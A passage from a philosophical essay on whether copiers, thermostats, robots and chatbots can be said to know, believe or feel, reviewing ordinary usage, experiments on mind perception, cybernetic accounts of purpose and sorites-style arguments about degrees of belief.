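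Suchman recorded a case in which a user relied on a conclusion that turned out to be wrong. The user put only the first page of a multi-page document in the automatic feeder, which takes all the pages at once. When the copies came out, she asked, "So it made four of the first?" Anyone who knew the machine would have realized from her question that there were more pages. The copier's sensors had registered only that something was in the feeder. When she replaced the first page with the second, the screen displayed an instruction to remove the original. She was waiting for the copier to act, but it would not proceed until she did.

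McCarthy would say that such failures show only how little the copier knows. In *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines*, he imagines a home climate controller that recognises each member of the family and remembers their preferred temperature. If the room is too hot, someone might suspect that the controller has confused her with Grandpa, that it has forgotten what she likes, or that it gives his comfort priority over hers. A child could ask a parent to tell it that Grandpa isn't home. These are ordinary things to say about a person, and each suggests something different to check. So the more a machine can do, the more of these conclusions hold up. But the as-if reading also predicts this, since a machine that behaves more like a person will behave as if it had more beliefs.

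### Literally true, a metaphor or a performance

The philosopher Carrie Figdor gives the fullest defence of a literal reading in *Pieces of Mind* (2018). Her examples come from biologists, who write that neurons anticipate rewards and that fruit flies make decisions. She argues that they use these words in the same sense as they do for people, partly because the same mathematical models fit both. Psychologists explain how long people take to make a simple choice with a model in which evidence for each option builds up, with some random noise, until it reaches a limit and the person chooses. Researchers found that this model also fits fruit flies telling a stronger smell from a weaker one. Figdor argues that scientists have therefore discovered that flies decide, much as they might discover a familiar substance in an unexpected place.

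One objection to Figdor's argument is that the same equation describes a swinging pendulum and some electrical circuits, yet no one thinks that a circuit swings. Figdor's defenders can reply that both literally oscillate. The objection then depends on whether "know" is more like "swing" or "oscillate". Taking "the copier knows" literally also requires a model of human knowledge that fits the copier's feeler and sensor as closely as the model of decision-making fits flies. Without one, Figdor's argument doesn't apply to the photocopier, though it might apply to some thermostats if a model of how animals regulate their temperature fitted them too.

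Unlike the other views, Figdor's predicts that if the talk is literal in her sense, it should follow the models rather than the machine's appearance. Whether a plain box or a robot with a friendly face decides would depend on whether it fitted the model of decision-making. Speakers who learned how each machine worked should change what they say accordingly.

People who favour metaphor can point out that mental words appear alongside other figures of speech. Kempton's farmer called the furnace "she" and said that it would "kick off", and nobody supposes that he meant either literally. Metaphor also explains why only some of the ordinary conclusions hold, since a speaker who compares a thermostat to a little person uses the helpful parts of the comparison and ignores the rest. If the talk is metaphorical, speakers should be able to call the thermostat a little person one minute and a watchman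 the next without feeling that they have contradicted themselves. They should also accept a plain substitute. The forum technician could have replaced "thinks the tray is empty" with "is getting the empty-tray signal when there's paper in it", and his advice would have been the same. We can't do this with a colleague's belief, because we don't know what we would put in its place.

That argument is strongest for people who understand the machine. Suchman's users asked why the copier wanted the unit open. They had no idea what it was responding to, so they couldn't have supplied a plain substitute, and they may not have had a definite meaning in mind. Figdor could also reply, as McCarthy could, that descriptions at different levels need not compete.

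In *Social Robots as Depictions of Social Agents* (2023), the psychologist Herbert Clark and the linguist Kerstin Fischer explain how people can chat with a social robot while knowing that it is a machine. They compare the robot to a puppet. Someone who talks to a ventriloquist's dummy knows that it is made of wood but goes along with the character it portrays, and can stop at any moment to admire the carving. On this view, what people say about the robot's thoughts is about the character. Unlike the other two views, this one predicts that people will hold someone else responsible for what the character does, as they hold the ventriloquist responsible for the dummy's insults.

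The journal printed replies with the article. Petersen and Almor, in *Anthropomorphism, Not Depiction, Explains Interaction with Social Robots*, argue that people respond in the same ways where nothing is depicted, so a more general tendency explains the behaviour better. Eng, Yam and Gray, in *People Treat Social Robots as Real Social Agents*, hold that anyone faced with something that moves and talks treats it as having a mind, not as a mere representation. Veit and Browning, in *Social Robots and the Intentional Stance*, use Dennett's stances to explain how people can treat one machine as both an artifact and an agent.

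Clark and Fischer's theory is about social robots, so its failure to explain thermostats isn't a fair criticism. But people say that a thermostat feels cold even though it doesn't portray anyone, which supports Petersen and Almor's suspicion that something more general is at work. The theory better explains how people treated the copier's help system, which gave instructions in English sentences. One of Suchman's users even told the screen that she was lifting the unit as instructed. The theory fits less well with the pair who thought the copier had noticed their badly placed document. They thought it had detected a real problem, whereas someone watching a puppet complain of the cold doesn't conclude that the theatre is cold.

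## Experiments on which mental states people grant to machines

Psychologists and philosophers have asked people directly whether machines, mostly robots, can do things like know, plan or feel. What people say at a copier doesn't show how they would answer such questions. The answers also help to show whether people think of minds as the continuum claim describes. If people rank everything on one scale, from no mind to a full human mind, a machine they rank low for feeling pain should rank equally low for memory and planning.

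### One scale or several

Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007), in *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, ran online surveys about thirteen characters, including people at several stages of life, a man in a persistent vegetative state, a dead woman, a frog, a dog, a chimpanzee, God, and a sociable robot called Kismet. Each survey covered either one of eighteen capacities, such as feeling pain, or one of six other questions, such as which character the respondent liked more. Respondents compared all 78 pairs of characters. About 2,000 people completed 2,399 surveys.

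The researchers then looked for capacities whose ratings rose and fell together from one character to another, and found two groups. They called one Experience, whose clearest members were hunger, fear and pain, and the other Agency, whose clearest members were self-control, morality and memory. Respondents gave God a great deal of Agency but little Experience. In the paper's chart, Kismet is near the bottom for Experience and somewhat higher for Agency.

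If people judge minds on two scales, they have no single order for ranking them. A five-month-old baby gets hungry and frightened but can't make plans. Asking whether the baby or God has more mind is like asking whether a long, thin plank is bigger than a short, thick one.

A single scale fits these results better than the names Experience and Agency suggest. The statistical method first finds the scale that accounts for as much of the variation in the ratings as possible, then a second scale for what is left. The paper's figures for these are 88% and 8%. The method then rotates the two scales so that each capacity lies as close as possible to one or the other. The paper attaches its percentages to Experience and Agency, but they fit the scales before rotation. After rotation, the published figures for the eighteen capacities imply that Experience and Agency account for about 48% each. So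 one general scale of more and less mind would account for most of the differences among these characters, with exceptions such as God. Harvard University's *What does it mean to have a mind?* (2007) announced that the findings "overturn" the idea that people see mind along a single continuum. The Harvard Crimson's *How do we know who has a mind?* used the word "modify", which is more accurate.

The best evidence for treating Agency and Experience as separate comes from the moral questions. When Gray and colleagues asked which of two characters would more deserve punishment for causing a death, the answers correlated strongly with Agency (0.82) and only weakly with Experience (0.22). When they asked which character it would be more painful to harm, the pattern reversed, with correlations of 0.85 for Experience and 0.26 for Agency. With only thirteen characters, one or two unusual ones could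 change these figures considerably, but the contrast is large.

Two details of the method limit what we can learn about machines from the survey. First, the description of Kismet already used mental language. Respondents read that Kismet "perceives" social signals and delivers "his own signals" in return (*Supporting Online Material for Dimensions of Mind Perception*, 2007). Second, respondents only compared characters with one another, and the researchers then rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1. Kismet's low score for Experience therefore shows only that people thought it felt less than other characters did, not whether they thought it felt a little or nothing.

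Later researchers have found more than two groups of mental capacities. In *Experimental Philosophy of Consciousness*, the philosopher Kevin Reuter describes a study by Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017), who objected that respondents in earlier work had each considered only one capacity at a time. They gave each person a single thing to think about, such as a beetle or a robot, and asked about many capacities. The answers fell into three groups, which they called body (hunger, pain, fear), heart (embarrassment, pride) and mind (seeing, remembering, choosing). People granted robots the capacities of mind far more readily than the others. Bertram Malle found three similar groups in 2019 with a larger set of capacities. *Beliefs About the Development of Mental Life* reports that when researchers asked American adults about infants and children, capacities for distress and frustration formed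 their own group, separate from love and humour. The number of groups evidently depends on what researchers ask about, but they have nearly always found a division between bodily feelings and thinking.

It isn't clear which side of that division a thermostat's one ability, sensing temperature, would fall on. *The Minds That Matter*, an experiment on whether children trust robots, described different robots as having capacities of the body, the heart or the mind. The researchers left sensing temperatures out of the description of the robot with a mind because it might overlap with the capacities of the body.

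These experiments don't refute the whole continuum claim, even as an account of what people think, because someone could give up the single scale and still hold that machines and people differ by degree on each of two or three scales.

*The Eternal Robot* examined the distance between robots and humans more directly, using a thought experiment in which a human and a robot exchange body parts. If people placed "robot" and "human" at opposite ends of one scale, anything they rated 30% robot should have been rated 70% human. The ratings didn't add up this way. In the middle of the range, people were unwilling to use either word. This is evidence about the words "robot" and "human" more than about mind, but it suggests that people don't think of a machine as simply an incomplete person.

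Some studies assume a single scale in the way they ask their questions, so they can't test whether there is one. *The Intentional Stance Test-2* measures how far people adopt Dennett's intentional stance towards a robot by putting a mechanical explanation of its behaviour at one end of a scale and a mental explanation at the other. The paper acknowledges that it only assumes the two are opposed. A technician who says that a copier thinks its tray is empty because the feeler has snapped couldn't record his view on this scale, since he accepts both explanations.

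### Seeing red and feeling pain

Experiments about a simple robot show the gap between thinking and feeling most clearly. In *Two Conceptions of Subjective Experience*, Sytsma and Machery (2009) asked whether ordinary people group mental states as philosophers do. Philosophers usually put seeing red and feeling pain together, because there is something it is like to do either. The robot, Jimmy, had a video camera, wheels and two grasping arms. In one story it picked out an object by its colour, and in another it avoided something that would hurt a person. According to Reuter, people with little or no training in philosophy rated "Did Jimmy see red?" at 5.15 on average, on a scale from 1 ("clearly no") to 7 ("clearly yes"), and rated the question about pain at 2.54. People who had studied philosophy rated the question about seeing red at 3.48.

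In Sytsma and Machery's study, ordinary people were willing to say that a robot could see but not that it could suffer, while philosophers were reluctant to say either. The office worker who complained that his copier couldn't "see" its main tray was talking much as the ordinary respondents did.

An obvious objection is that "see" is ambiguous. It may mean having a visual experience or only picking up information about what is in front of one, and people may have granted Jimmy only the second. Sytsma (2018) discusses this objection in *Experiencers and the Ambiguity Objection*, and he and a colleague later tested it by asking whether Jimmy "experienced red". The average hardly changed. This would answer the objection well if everyone used "experience" as philosophers do, but Reuter also reports a study of ordinary usage, co-written by Sytsma, showing that they don't.

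Fiala, Arico and Nichols had a slightly different suspicion, that respondents had no other way to say the robot, Jimmy, had registered the colour. They let people tick any of several statements, including "Jimmy detected green" and "Jimmy saw green". Only 7 of the 25 people who read about the robot ticked "saw", compared with 16 of the 28 who read the same story about a human student called Timmy. This seems to strongly support the as-if reading, on which people say "saw" because they have no better word.

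But Sytsma, in *The Robots of the Dawn of Experimental Philosophy of Mind*, noticed an oddity in these results. Only half of the respondents had ticked that Timmy *detected* green, although he was a normal student who had just fetched the green box. Something about the list was putting people off true statements. Sytsma repeated the experiment four times, with between 85 and 127 people each time, and changed the list as he went:

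- With nearly the original wording, 42% ticked that Jimmy saw the colour.
- When "saw blue" became "saw the blue box", in line with the other statements, slightly more than half did.
- When he also moved "saw" to the top of the list, the figure rose again.
- When he removed "detected", a clear majority ticked "saw".

The third result matters most here because it counts against the idea that "saw" was only a substitute for "detected". These respondents could have ticked only "detected", but most of those who read about Jimmy ticked "saw" as well, or instead. The series also shows how much such figures depend on wording, since the share who said that a robot saw rose from 28% to a majority although the robot stayed the same.

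Sytsma and Machery first proposed that people deny that robots feel pain because they deny them any state that feels pleasant or unpleasant. In a further experiment, respondents were more willing to say that a robot smelled something neutral than that it smelled vomit or bananas. Sytsma later gave up this account. He now suggests that people think of colours and pains as out in the world, colours on boxes and pains in bodies. On this view, people say that the robot Jimmy sees red because the box is red, but deny that it feels pain because they think there is no pain in its metal arm. If he is right, people should be willing to say that a thermostat senses the cold in the room, but not that it suffers from it. Kempton's householders, who spoke of a thermostat "feeling it is too cold", may have meant only that it senses the cold.

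Peressini (2014), in *Blurring Two Conceptions of Subjective Experience*, warns that experiments with "artificial experiencers" have limits. People who deny that the robot Jimmy feels pain may be expressing a view about robots rather than about what pain is. This is a problem for Sytsma and Machery, who wanted to learn about the concept of experience, but less of a problem for anyone studying what people think about machines.

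People divide thinking from feeling in a similar way when they talk about companies. In a study by Knobe and Prinz (2008), which Reuter summarises, people found it natural to say that a corporation "regrets its recent decision" (6.1 out of 7) but odd to say that it "feels regret" (2.8). Arico later showed that the comparison was unfair, because only the first phrase includes what the regret is about. When he varied the wording and the object of the regret separately, the word "feeling" made no difference, but adding "about the court's ruling" made a large one. The same unfair comparison is easy to make with machines, for example by setting "The copier knows it's out of paper" against "The copier is unhappy", which leaves out what the copier is unhappy about.

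### A baby made of silicon and steel

Jimmy is a crude machine, and perhaps people would grant feelings to one that behaved exactly like a living thing. McLaughlin and Rose (2018), in *On the Matter of Robot Minds*, tested this with a story about a company that makes robot babies. A person could look after one for a whole day without realizing it wasn't human. It cries if someone pinches it, and its forehead grows moist in the sun, but it has silicon chips and steel where a human baby has neurons. The company also makes robot koalas, praying mantises and Venus flytraps.

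The 81 people whose answers counted read about each robot and its living counterpart in the same situation, such as being stung by a bee or being in the sun on a warm day. They then rated, from 1 to 6, how far they agreed that each one felt pain or warmth. They attributed these sensations much more readily to the living things than to the robots. They attributed them more readily even to a Venus flytrap than to the robot baby, although the robot behaves just like a human infant. McLaughlin and Rose suggest that people regard the plant as closer to us in what it is made of.

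The procedure probably enlarged the gap. The story emphasized silicon and steel, and participants always rated the robot before the living thing, so they could hardly miss which difference they were meant to consider. However, the people who read about Jimmy saw only one story, so they had no one to compare the robot with, and they also denied that it felt pain.

People doubted that the robot baby felt warm, even though it responds to the sun just as a baby does. A thermostat's strip of brass and steel isn't made of flesh either, and it does far less than the robot, so people would probably be surer that a thermostat doesn't feel warm. This is a guess, because the story included nothing as simple as a thermostat.

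Knowing how a machine works seems to have opposite effects on the abilities and the emotions people attribute to it. *Optimus Primed*, a study of how people picture robots, found that those whose picture included programming were more likely to credit a robot with the abilities it needs to deal with its surroundings, and less likely to credit it with emotions. This is only a correlation, but it would explain why a technician can say without embarrassment that a copier thinks something, yet never say that it is sad.

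### Quick and considered answers

People answering a survey have time to think, so their answers may differ from their first reactions. Arico, Fiala, Goldberg and Nichols (2011) proposed that we attribute mental states by two routes. The fast route responds to simple cues, such as eyes, distinctive movement and behaviour that depends on what others do. When something has these cues, we are inclined to attribute all sorts of mental states to it, including pain. The slow route is deliberate reasoning, which can overrule the fast one.

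To test the fast route, researchers timed people as they said, as quickly as they could, whether various things had various properties. People took longer to deny feelings to insects, which have the cues, than to vehicles and other things without the cues. The delay is consistent with people having to suppress an inclination to say yes, but they might also have been slower only because they were unsure about insects.

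On this theory, people who denied that Jimmy felt pain had overruled their first reaction. Sytsma accepts that they were probably thinking it over, but he and Machery found that further thought didn't make people take back the claim that Jimmy saw. They tested reflection with three questions that had tempting wrong answers, and most people who got at least one right still said that Jimmy saw blue. So did most people who read the story on a printout so poor that they had to slow down. McLaughlin and Rose gave the same test to 170 people who read about the robot babies and animals, and the more reflective ones were generally less willing to say that the robots had sensations. Thinking harder appears to make people less willing to say that machines feel, but not less willing to say that they see.

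The most useful experiment for interpreting everyday talk is reported in *How People Anthropomorphize Robots* (2008), by Fussell, Kiesler, Setlock and Yew. Participants read the transcript of a health interview conducted by either a robot or a human. The interviewer was polite in one version and rude in the other. Participants summarised the interview in their own words and said whether various adjectives applied to the interviewer. They used a good deal of human language for the robot in the transcript, but when later asked in general terms whether a robot interviewer would have moods, attitudes and feelings, they attributed very little to it.

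Participants may have described the robot figuratively and revealed what they really believed only in the general questions. But the descriptions concerned a particular robot, while the general questions concerned robots as a class, and people sometimes make an exception for an individual to what they believe about a group. Participants who had read about a robot also attributed somewhat more to robots in the general questions than those who had read about a human, which is odd if they had been speaking figuratively. The experiment does show that a person's considered opinion of a machine can't be inferred from how she describes it, and this is probably true of photocopiers too.

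Some evidence suggests that people's immediate response to a machine is also weaker than their response to a person. The review *Social Robots to Test Flexibility of Human Social Cognition* describes a brain-imaging study in which people interacted with a human, a robot and a computer program. Brain areas that people use to think about other minds became active only with the human partner.

The fast route can't explain why anyone says that a thermostat thinks the room is cold, because a thermostat has no eyes and its one moving part is inside the case. A copier at least displays messages in response to what its user does. If people describe both machines in mental terms, something other than eyes and movement must be prompting them.

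### What prompts people to see a mind

Movement alone is sometimes enough to make people describe objects as if they had minds. In *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (1944), Heider and Simmel showed students a short film in which two triangles and a circle move around a rectangle with a flap that opens and shuts. They asked one group of 34 to write down what happened. All but one described the shapes as living beings, mostly people, who chased, fought and hid. The students presumably didn't believe the triangles were alive, but the film was easier to describe that way. A plain account of the shapes' positions would have been long and hard to remember.

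In *On Seeing Human*, Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo (2007) proposed a more general explanation of anthropomorphism with three parts. People know more about human beings than about anything else, so this knowledge comes to mind first when they meet something unfamiliar. They also want to understand and predict what things will do, and they want company. Anthropomorphism should therefore increase when a thing looks or acts human, when it is hard to predict, and when people are lonely.

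Waytz and colleagues (2010), in *Making Sense by Making Sentient*, tested whether people attribute more of a mind to gadgets that seem unpredictable. People whose computers broke down more often were more inclined to say that the computer seemed to have a mind of its own. In another experiment, people read about devices such as an alarm clock on wheels that rolls away from its owner, and they attributed more of a mind to a device when the description made it sound unpredictable.

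This theory fits the baffled newcomers whom Suchman filmed, but not the technician on the repair forum, who already suspected the sensor. It also doesn't fit thermostats, which aren't hard to predict. At most it explains why puzzled people talk this way, and the others may just find the words convenient.

Experiments with appliances as simple as a thermostat are rare. Weisman, Dweck and Markman included a stapler, a car and a computer in one of their surveys, alongside animals and people. Among household machines, researchers have paid more attention to those that move or talk. *A child-robot theater afterschool program can promote children's conceptualization of social robots* mentions a study in which children aged 4 to 11 held different beliefs about the agency of a robot vacuum cleaner, a voice assistant and a humanoid robot. It also mentions evidence that children and adults attribute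 more feeling to humanoid robots than to robots with mechanical faces.

The usual questionnaires may also be unsuited to appliances. *Semantic Differential Scale Method Can Reveal Multi-Dimensional Aspects of Mind Perception* (Takahashi, Ban and Asada, 2016) points out that people sometimes see a mind in a non-living thing to which they would never attribute hunger. The study instead had people rate things on scales between opposite adjectives, and found two dimensions, emotion and intelligence, that corresponded to Experience and Agency. A thermostat would presumably score nothing for hunger, but might score a little higher on a scale from "stupid" to "clever".

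Other research looks at what people do rather than what they say they believe. Nass and Moon (2000), in *Machines and Mindlessness*, reviewed experiments in which people applied social rules to desktop computers. In one, people who had just worked with a computer rated it more favourably when the same computer asked for the rating than when a different one did, as if they wanted to spare its feelings. They denied that they would ever do this. Nass and Moon concluded that people treated the computer as a person out of unthinking habits of politeness, not because of any belief about it.

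In *The CASA Theory No Longer Applies to Desktop Computers* (2023), Heyselaar repeated the politeness experiment but did not find the original effect. She suggested that people respond socially only to technology that is still new to them. If so, politeness toward machines and talk about their mental states have different causes, because people still say that a thermostat thinks the room is cold, though thermostats have been familiar for generations.

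### What people say about chatbots

Because chatbots converse fluently, people should attribute mental states to them more readily than to Jimmy or Kismet. For *Folk Psychological Attributions of Consciousness to Large Language Models*, Colombatto and Fleming (2024) asked 300 people in the United States about ChatGPT. About two-thirds thought there was at least some possibility that it had experience, and more frequent users tended to attribute more experience to it.

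The figure is less startling beside the results of other surveys. Anthis and colleagues (2025), in *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds*, found that one in five American adults in 2023 believed some AI systems were already sentient. Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, asked how likely it was that an AI system with subjective experience would exist by 2024. The median answer was 5% among 838 members of the public and 1% among 582 AI researchers. The three surveys may have found much the same opinion, since someone who thinks there is a 5% chance could truthfully tell Colombatto and Fleming that there is some possibility and tell Anthis and colleagues that she doesn't believe it. Chatbots could do much less at the time of these surveys than they can now, so the results are a baseline for measuring later opinion.

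People seem to care which kind of mind a machine might have. *Feeling robots and human zombies* argues that humanlike robots are unsettling because they prompt the idea that they can feel. A computer that could plan and act troubled people less than one that could sense and have emotions. People who say that a copier knows it is out of paper are attributing the less disturbing kind of mind to it, which may be one reason the remark bothers no one.

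### Whether most people could be wrong

McLaughlin and Rose's results show that a popular answer may be a bad one. Their respondents were more willing to attribute pain and itches to a Venus flytrap than to a robot baby, but McLaughlin and Rose see no reason to think that a flytrap feels anything. They nevertheless say that anyone who thinks behaviour is enough for feeling has to show that people are wrong to disagree. This demand is fair if people have considered the matter and have some evidence, but it has less force when most of them have spent ten minutes on a story about an imaginary company.

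Opinion is better evidence when an argument depends on what is obvious. Searle took it as obvious that people have beliefs and thermostats don't, and a survey could at least test whether others agree. Sytsma and Machery used their results against the claim, made by some philosophers, that everyone is aware from their own case that seeing red and feeling pain are both conscious. If that were so, they argue, people would have given the same answer about both when asked about the robot Jimmy. The argument has a gap, since people might recognise the likeness in themselves and still think that a robot could do one and not the other. Survey results are still relevant to that argument, but they wouldn't help answer Chalmers's question about the thermostat. If every respondent denied that it felt anything, that would only confirm that his suggestion is unpopular.

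## Whether advanced computers differ from thermostats only in degree

We can't learn from opinion surveys whether advanced computers differ from thermostats in kind or only in degree. People who say the difference is only one of degree could be making any of four claims.

People who say that advanced computers differ from thermostats only in degree may mean that computers have more states of the same kind. A wall thermostat has two or three states that McCarthy would call beliefs, and a computer would have millions, none more remarkable than the thermostat's. They may mean that the computer's states are also more connected, so that one can lead to another or count against it. They may mean that belief has a vague boundary, as baldness does. Thermostats could then clearly lack beliefs and people clearly have them, while for some machines in between neither answer would be right. Or they may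 accept the continuum claim, which says that belief has no boundary and that thermostats have a little of it and people have a great deal.

McCarthy's position differs slightly from the last of these. In *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines* he writes that machines have intellectual qualities "to differing extents", but he sets the minimum for having any just low enough to include thermostats. Jonathan Bennett sets it slightly too high for them to qualify.

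### A thermostat in two spreadsheets

A thought experiment that began with Ned Block separates having more states from having richer connections. Pelczar, in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, describes a version in which a computer takes over from a person's brain and controls the body by radio. The computer has a vast number of spreadsheets, each with three columns. At every moment it looks up the present state of the body's senses in column one, sends the muscles the signals listed in column two, and opens the sheet whose number appears in column three. Whoever filled in the sheets made sure the body would behave exactly as it would have with its own brain. Philosophers call this system Blockhead.

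A thermostat set to 20 °C fits the same format and needs only two sheets. Sheet 1 applies while the furnace is off. If the temperature is 19 °C or below, the instruction is to close the contact and go to Sheet 2. Otherwise, it is to leave the contact open and stay on Sheet 1. Sheet 2 applies while the furnace is on. If the temperature is 21 °C or above, the instruction is to open the contact and return to Sheet 1. Otherwise, it is to leave the contact closed and stay on Sheet 2.

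In principle, adding enough rows and sheets would turn these two sheets into Blockhead. Nobody could do it in practice, since a body with only a hundred on-off sensors would need 2^100 rows, or about 10^30, on every sheet. But if having a mind required only enough states of the kind a thermostat has, Blockhead would have one.

Pelczar explains that philosophers disagree about whether Blockhead has a mind. On the most widely held view, which he calls mainstream functionalism, a brain has a mind because of how all its parts work together, including those between the senses and the muscles. Blockhead has no mind on this view because its parts don't work together in the right way. On input-output functionalism, which Pelczar defends in a modified form, the internal parts don't matter, and Blockhead has whatever mental states the person had.

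The mainstream view seems to me to fit ordinary talk about belief better.

A person who learns that the paper tray is empty can use that fact to answer a question, fetch paper or warn a colleague. Blockhead has a separate entry for each of these responses, and no single state leads to all of them. The claim that advanced computers are like thermostats but with richer connections is therefore stronger than the claim that they just have more states.

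### A scale from 1943

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow proposed a single explicit scale for machines and living things. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces their essay to Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build an anti-aircraft predictor, a device meant to work out from an aeroplane's track where it would be when a shell arrived.

The classification ignores what is inside an object and considers only how its output depends on its input. It narrows behaviour down in stages:

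- Active behaviour draws its energy from the object itself. A thrown stone's behaviour is passive.
- Purposeful behaviour "may be interpreted" as directed to a goal, which is some final condition. A clock runs in an orderly way but not towards any final condition, so it doesn't qualify.
- Feedback behaviour uses signals from the goal to correct errors on the way. A frog's strike at a fly is purposeful, but it is too fast for the frog to correct.
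- Predictive behaviour aims at where the goal will be. A cat runs to where the mouse is going, whereas an amoeba merely follows whatever attracts it.
- Prediction has orders. The cat predicts one path, and someone who throws a stone at a moving target has to predict two, the target's and the stone's. Shooting with a bow and arrow requires a higher order still.

A thermostat with its furnace uses feedback but not prediction. A photocopier's paper feed ranks lower. Its sensors can stop the motor when a sheet is late, but they can't steer the sheet while it moves, so the feed is more like the frog's strike. The copier does use feedback to hold a set temperature in the hot rollers that fix the toner, so in effect it contains a thermostat.

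The essay's best evidence of a real likeness between machines and people is a fault they share. If a machine that chases a moving light overcorrects, it swings too far one way, then further the other way, and finally misses. Patients with damage to the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, have a similar problem. When they lift a glass of water, the hand swings more and more widely as it nears the mouth, and the water spills. Rosenblueth and colleagues suggested that the cerebellum controls the feedback in purposeful movement. The same analysis explains both failures, so the likeness is more than a convenient way of speaking. But the analysis concerns the control of movement, and doesn't show whether the machine believes that the light is on its left.

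Rosenblueth and colleagues claimed less for their scale than a believer in the continuum might want. They admitted that each division picks out one feature arbitrarily and that other classifications were possible. They had "so far" found no difference in kind between the behaviour of machines and organisms, but they found deep differences inside them. They suggested that a difference of degree, people's capacity for higher orders of prediction, might help explain the apparent discontinuity between human behaviour and that of other mammals.

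"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" applies a different standard of purpose to people than to behaviour in general. It calls the purpose of a person's voluntary act a physiological fact, because someone who reaches for a glass chooses the goal and not the individual muscle movements. For behaviour in general, it requires only that we can interpret the behaviour as directed to a goal. It describes some machines, such as target-seeking torpedoes, as intrinsically purposeful, but it doesn't identify anything in a torpedo that corresponds to choosing.

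### Taylor's criticism and the marble in the bowl

The philosopher Richard Taylor criticised these definitions in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950). Rosenblueth and colleagues define behaviour as any change in an object relative to its surroundings, so Taylor noted that a motionless object among moving ones would be behaving. This objection is minor, because the object wouldn't qualify as active. His more important objection is to the word "correlation". The 1943 essay defines a goal as a condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation with another object or event, but never explains what counts as a definite correlation. Taylor also doubted that anyone could identify the goal of an inanimate thing without tacitly bringing in human purposes.

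According to *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* (1990), the dispute was essentially about whether talk of purpose adds anything once we know the ordinary causes. The same question applies to talk of a thermostat's beliefs.

Rosenblueth and Wiener wrote *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior* in reply to Taylor, who, they observed, objected to nearly everything in their earlier essay. *The Engineering of Purpose* quotes an example from the reply, in which a car follows a man along a road, plainly to run him down. Rosenblueth and Wiener ask what important difference it would make to our analysis if the car had mechanical sense organs and controls instead of a driver.

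While the car is following the man, it makes little difference whether a driver controls it or a machine that can only steer towards him. If the man runs into a house, the driver might wait, go round to the back or ring the bell, but the machine would do none of these. *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* describes a similar case from Gerd Sommerhoff, who wrote about goal-directed behaviour in animals. A rat that has learned to walk through a maze to food will swim to it if the maze is flooded. Bennett's unity condition requires this flexibility, which a thermostat lacks.

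Taylor's worry about identifying goals also proved hard to answer. Later philosophers held that a system has a goal if it can reach the same state from different starting points and returns to it after a disturbance. Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, objects that a marble in a bowl does both. It rolls to the bottom from different starting points and returns there when pushed, but nobody thinks it has a goal.

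The philosopher Ernest Nagel tried to exclude the marble by requiring more complexity, and Bedau tests several versions of this requirement. One version requires at least two independent variables to govern the system, but a pendulum on a rubber band meets it because its length changes with the temperature. Another requires two independent forces to restore the system to its goal, but a steel pendulum with a magnet under it meets this one through gravity and magnetism. Requiring the two forces to be coordinated excludes the magnetic pendulum, but it also excludes the kidneys and muscles that keep a mammal's blood at about 90% water, and Bedau considers these a clear case of a system with a goal.

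Nagel's last proposal is that a system has a goal only if its own structure produces the balance between disturbing and restoring forces. A steam engine's speed governor passes this test, because it has no effect when someone disconnects it from the engine. But a marble that rolls back to the bottom of a bowl also passes, though it has no goal, because it stops returning if someone smashes the bowl. Bedau blames the failure of Nagel's proposals on the attempt to define goals without mentioning value.

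Nagel and the biologist Ernst Mayr disagreed about what makes something goal-directed, but both assumed they knew, apart from a few hard cases, which things were. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, questions that assumption and asks whether people might instead be projecting goals onto nature. If so, the marble example shows where people stop finding it natural to talk about goals, more than it refutes a definition of them.

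### Why small steps don't settle the matter

Bedau says that adding a magnet to a pendulum that has no goal won't give it one. That sounds right, and so does the same claim about adding a hinge or a wire. But a wall thermostat is a moving metal strip with a magnet beside it and two wires attached. If no single addition could ever give a thing a goal, then a thermostat, or even a cat, built from a pendulum one part at a time would have no goal.

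The same reasoning applies to belief. Imagine a row of machines numbered from 0 to 1,000. Machine 0 is a wall thermostat, machine 1,000 is an advanced computer, and each differs from the next by one small part. It seems that one small part can't make the difference between having beliefs and having none. So if machine 0 has no beliefs, neither does machine 1, nor machine 2, and so on up to the computer.

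Someone who starts at the other end reaches the opposite conclusion. If machine 1,000 has beliefs, so does machine 999, and so on down to the thermostat. Both arguments use the same premise, because "if machine *n* has no beliefs, neither does machine *n* + 1" is logically equivalent to "if machine *n* + 1 has beliefs, so does machine *n*". The premise gives no reason to start at one end rather than the other, and anyone who thinks that the computer has beliefs and the thermostat doesn't must reject it.

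This is a version of the sorites paradox, named after the Greek word for a heap, since removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else. One way to reject the premise is to say that there is a sharp boundary but nobody knows where it is. Another is to say that belief comes in degrees. If machine *n* has beliefs to degree *n*/1,000, each step adds only a thousandth, which is why the premise looks true, but the thousand steps together go from no belief to full belief. Dennett enriched his thermostat piece by piece and found no magic moment. On either account, he could be right that we would never notice one, but it wouldn't follow that the original thermostat had beliefs.

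Small steps can also change how a whole system works. Suppose a machine has 1,000 belief-like states, and engineers connect pairs of them at random, one link at a time. The mathematicians Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi showed in 1960 that a large connected group starts to form in such a network at around 500 links. With 250 links, the largest connected group will usually have only ten or twenty members. With 1,000 links, about 800 of the states belong to a single group, so a change in one state could affect most of the others rather than almost none. Random connection is a simplification, but the example shows how Davidson could be right that beliefs come only in large, connected sets even if a machine acquired the connections one by one.

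Minsky describes a similar effect in learning. A child who spoons sand into a pail usually cares only about filling it. If she became interested in how she was getting better at it, she might learn how to learn, and use that skill to acquire others, until a small initial difference had become an "awesome, qualitative change". He guesses that genius arises from ordinary abilities in this way, and expects that machines could develop in the same way.

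None of this proves that computers differ from thermostats in kind. A difference can be large and still be one of degree, like the difference in weight between a mouse and a whale. To decide whether this one is, we have to look at what the machines do.

### Five machines compared

The table compares the two running examples with three more capable machines. A learning thermostat adjusts its schedule to suit a household. A language-model agent is a program built around a language model, a network trained on a large amount of text to predict what comes next. The agent has tools, such as a web browser or a way to run programs, and uses the results of one step to choose the next. By 2026, people were giving such agents long programming jobs and leaving them to work. The entries describe typical machines, and calling a state "belief-like" leaves open whether it is a belief.

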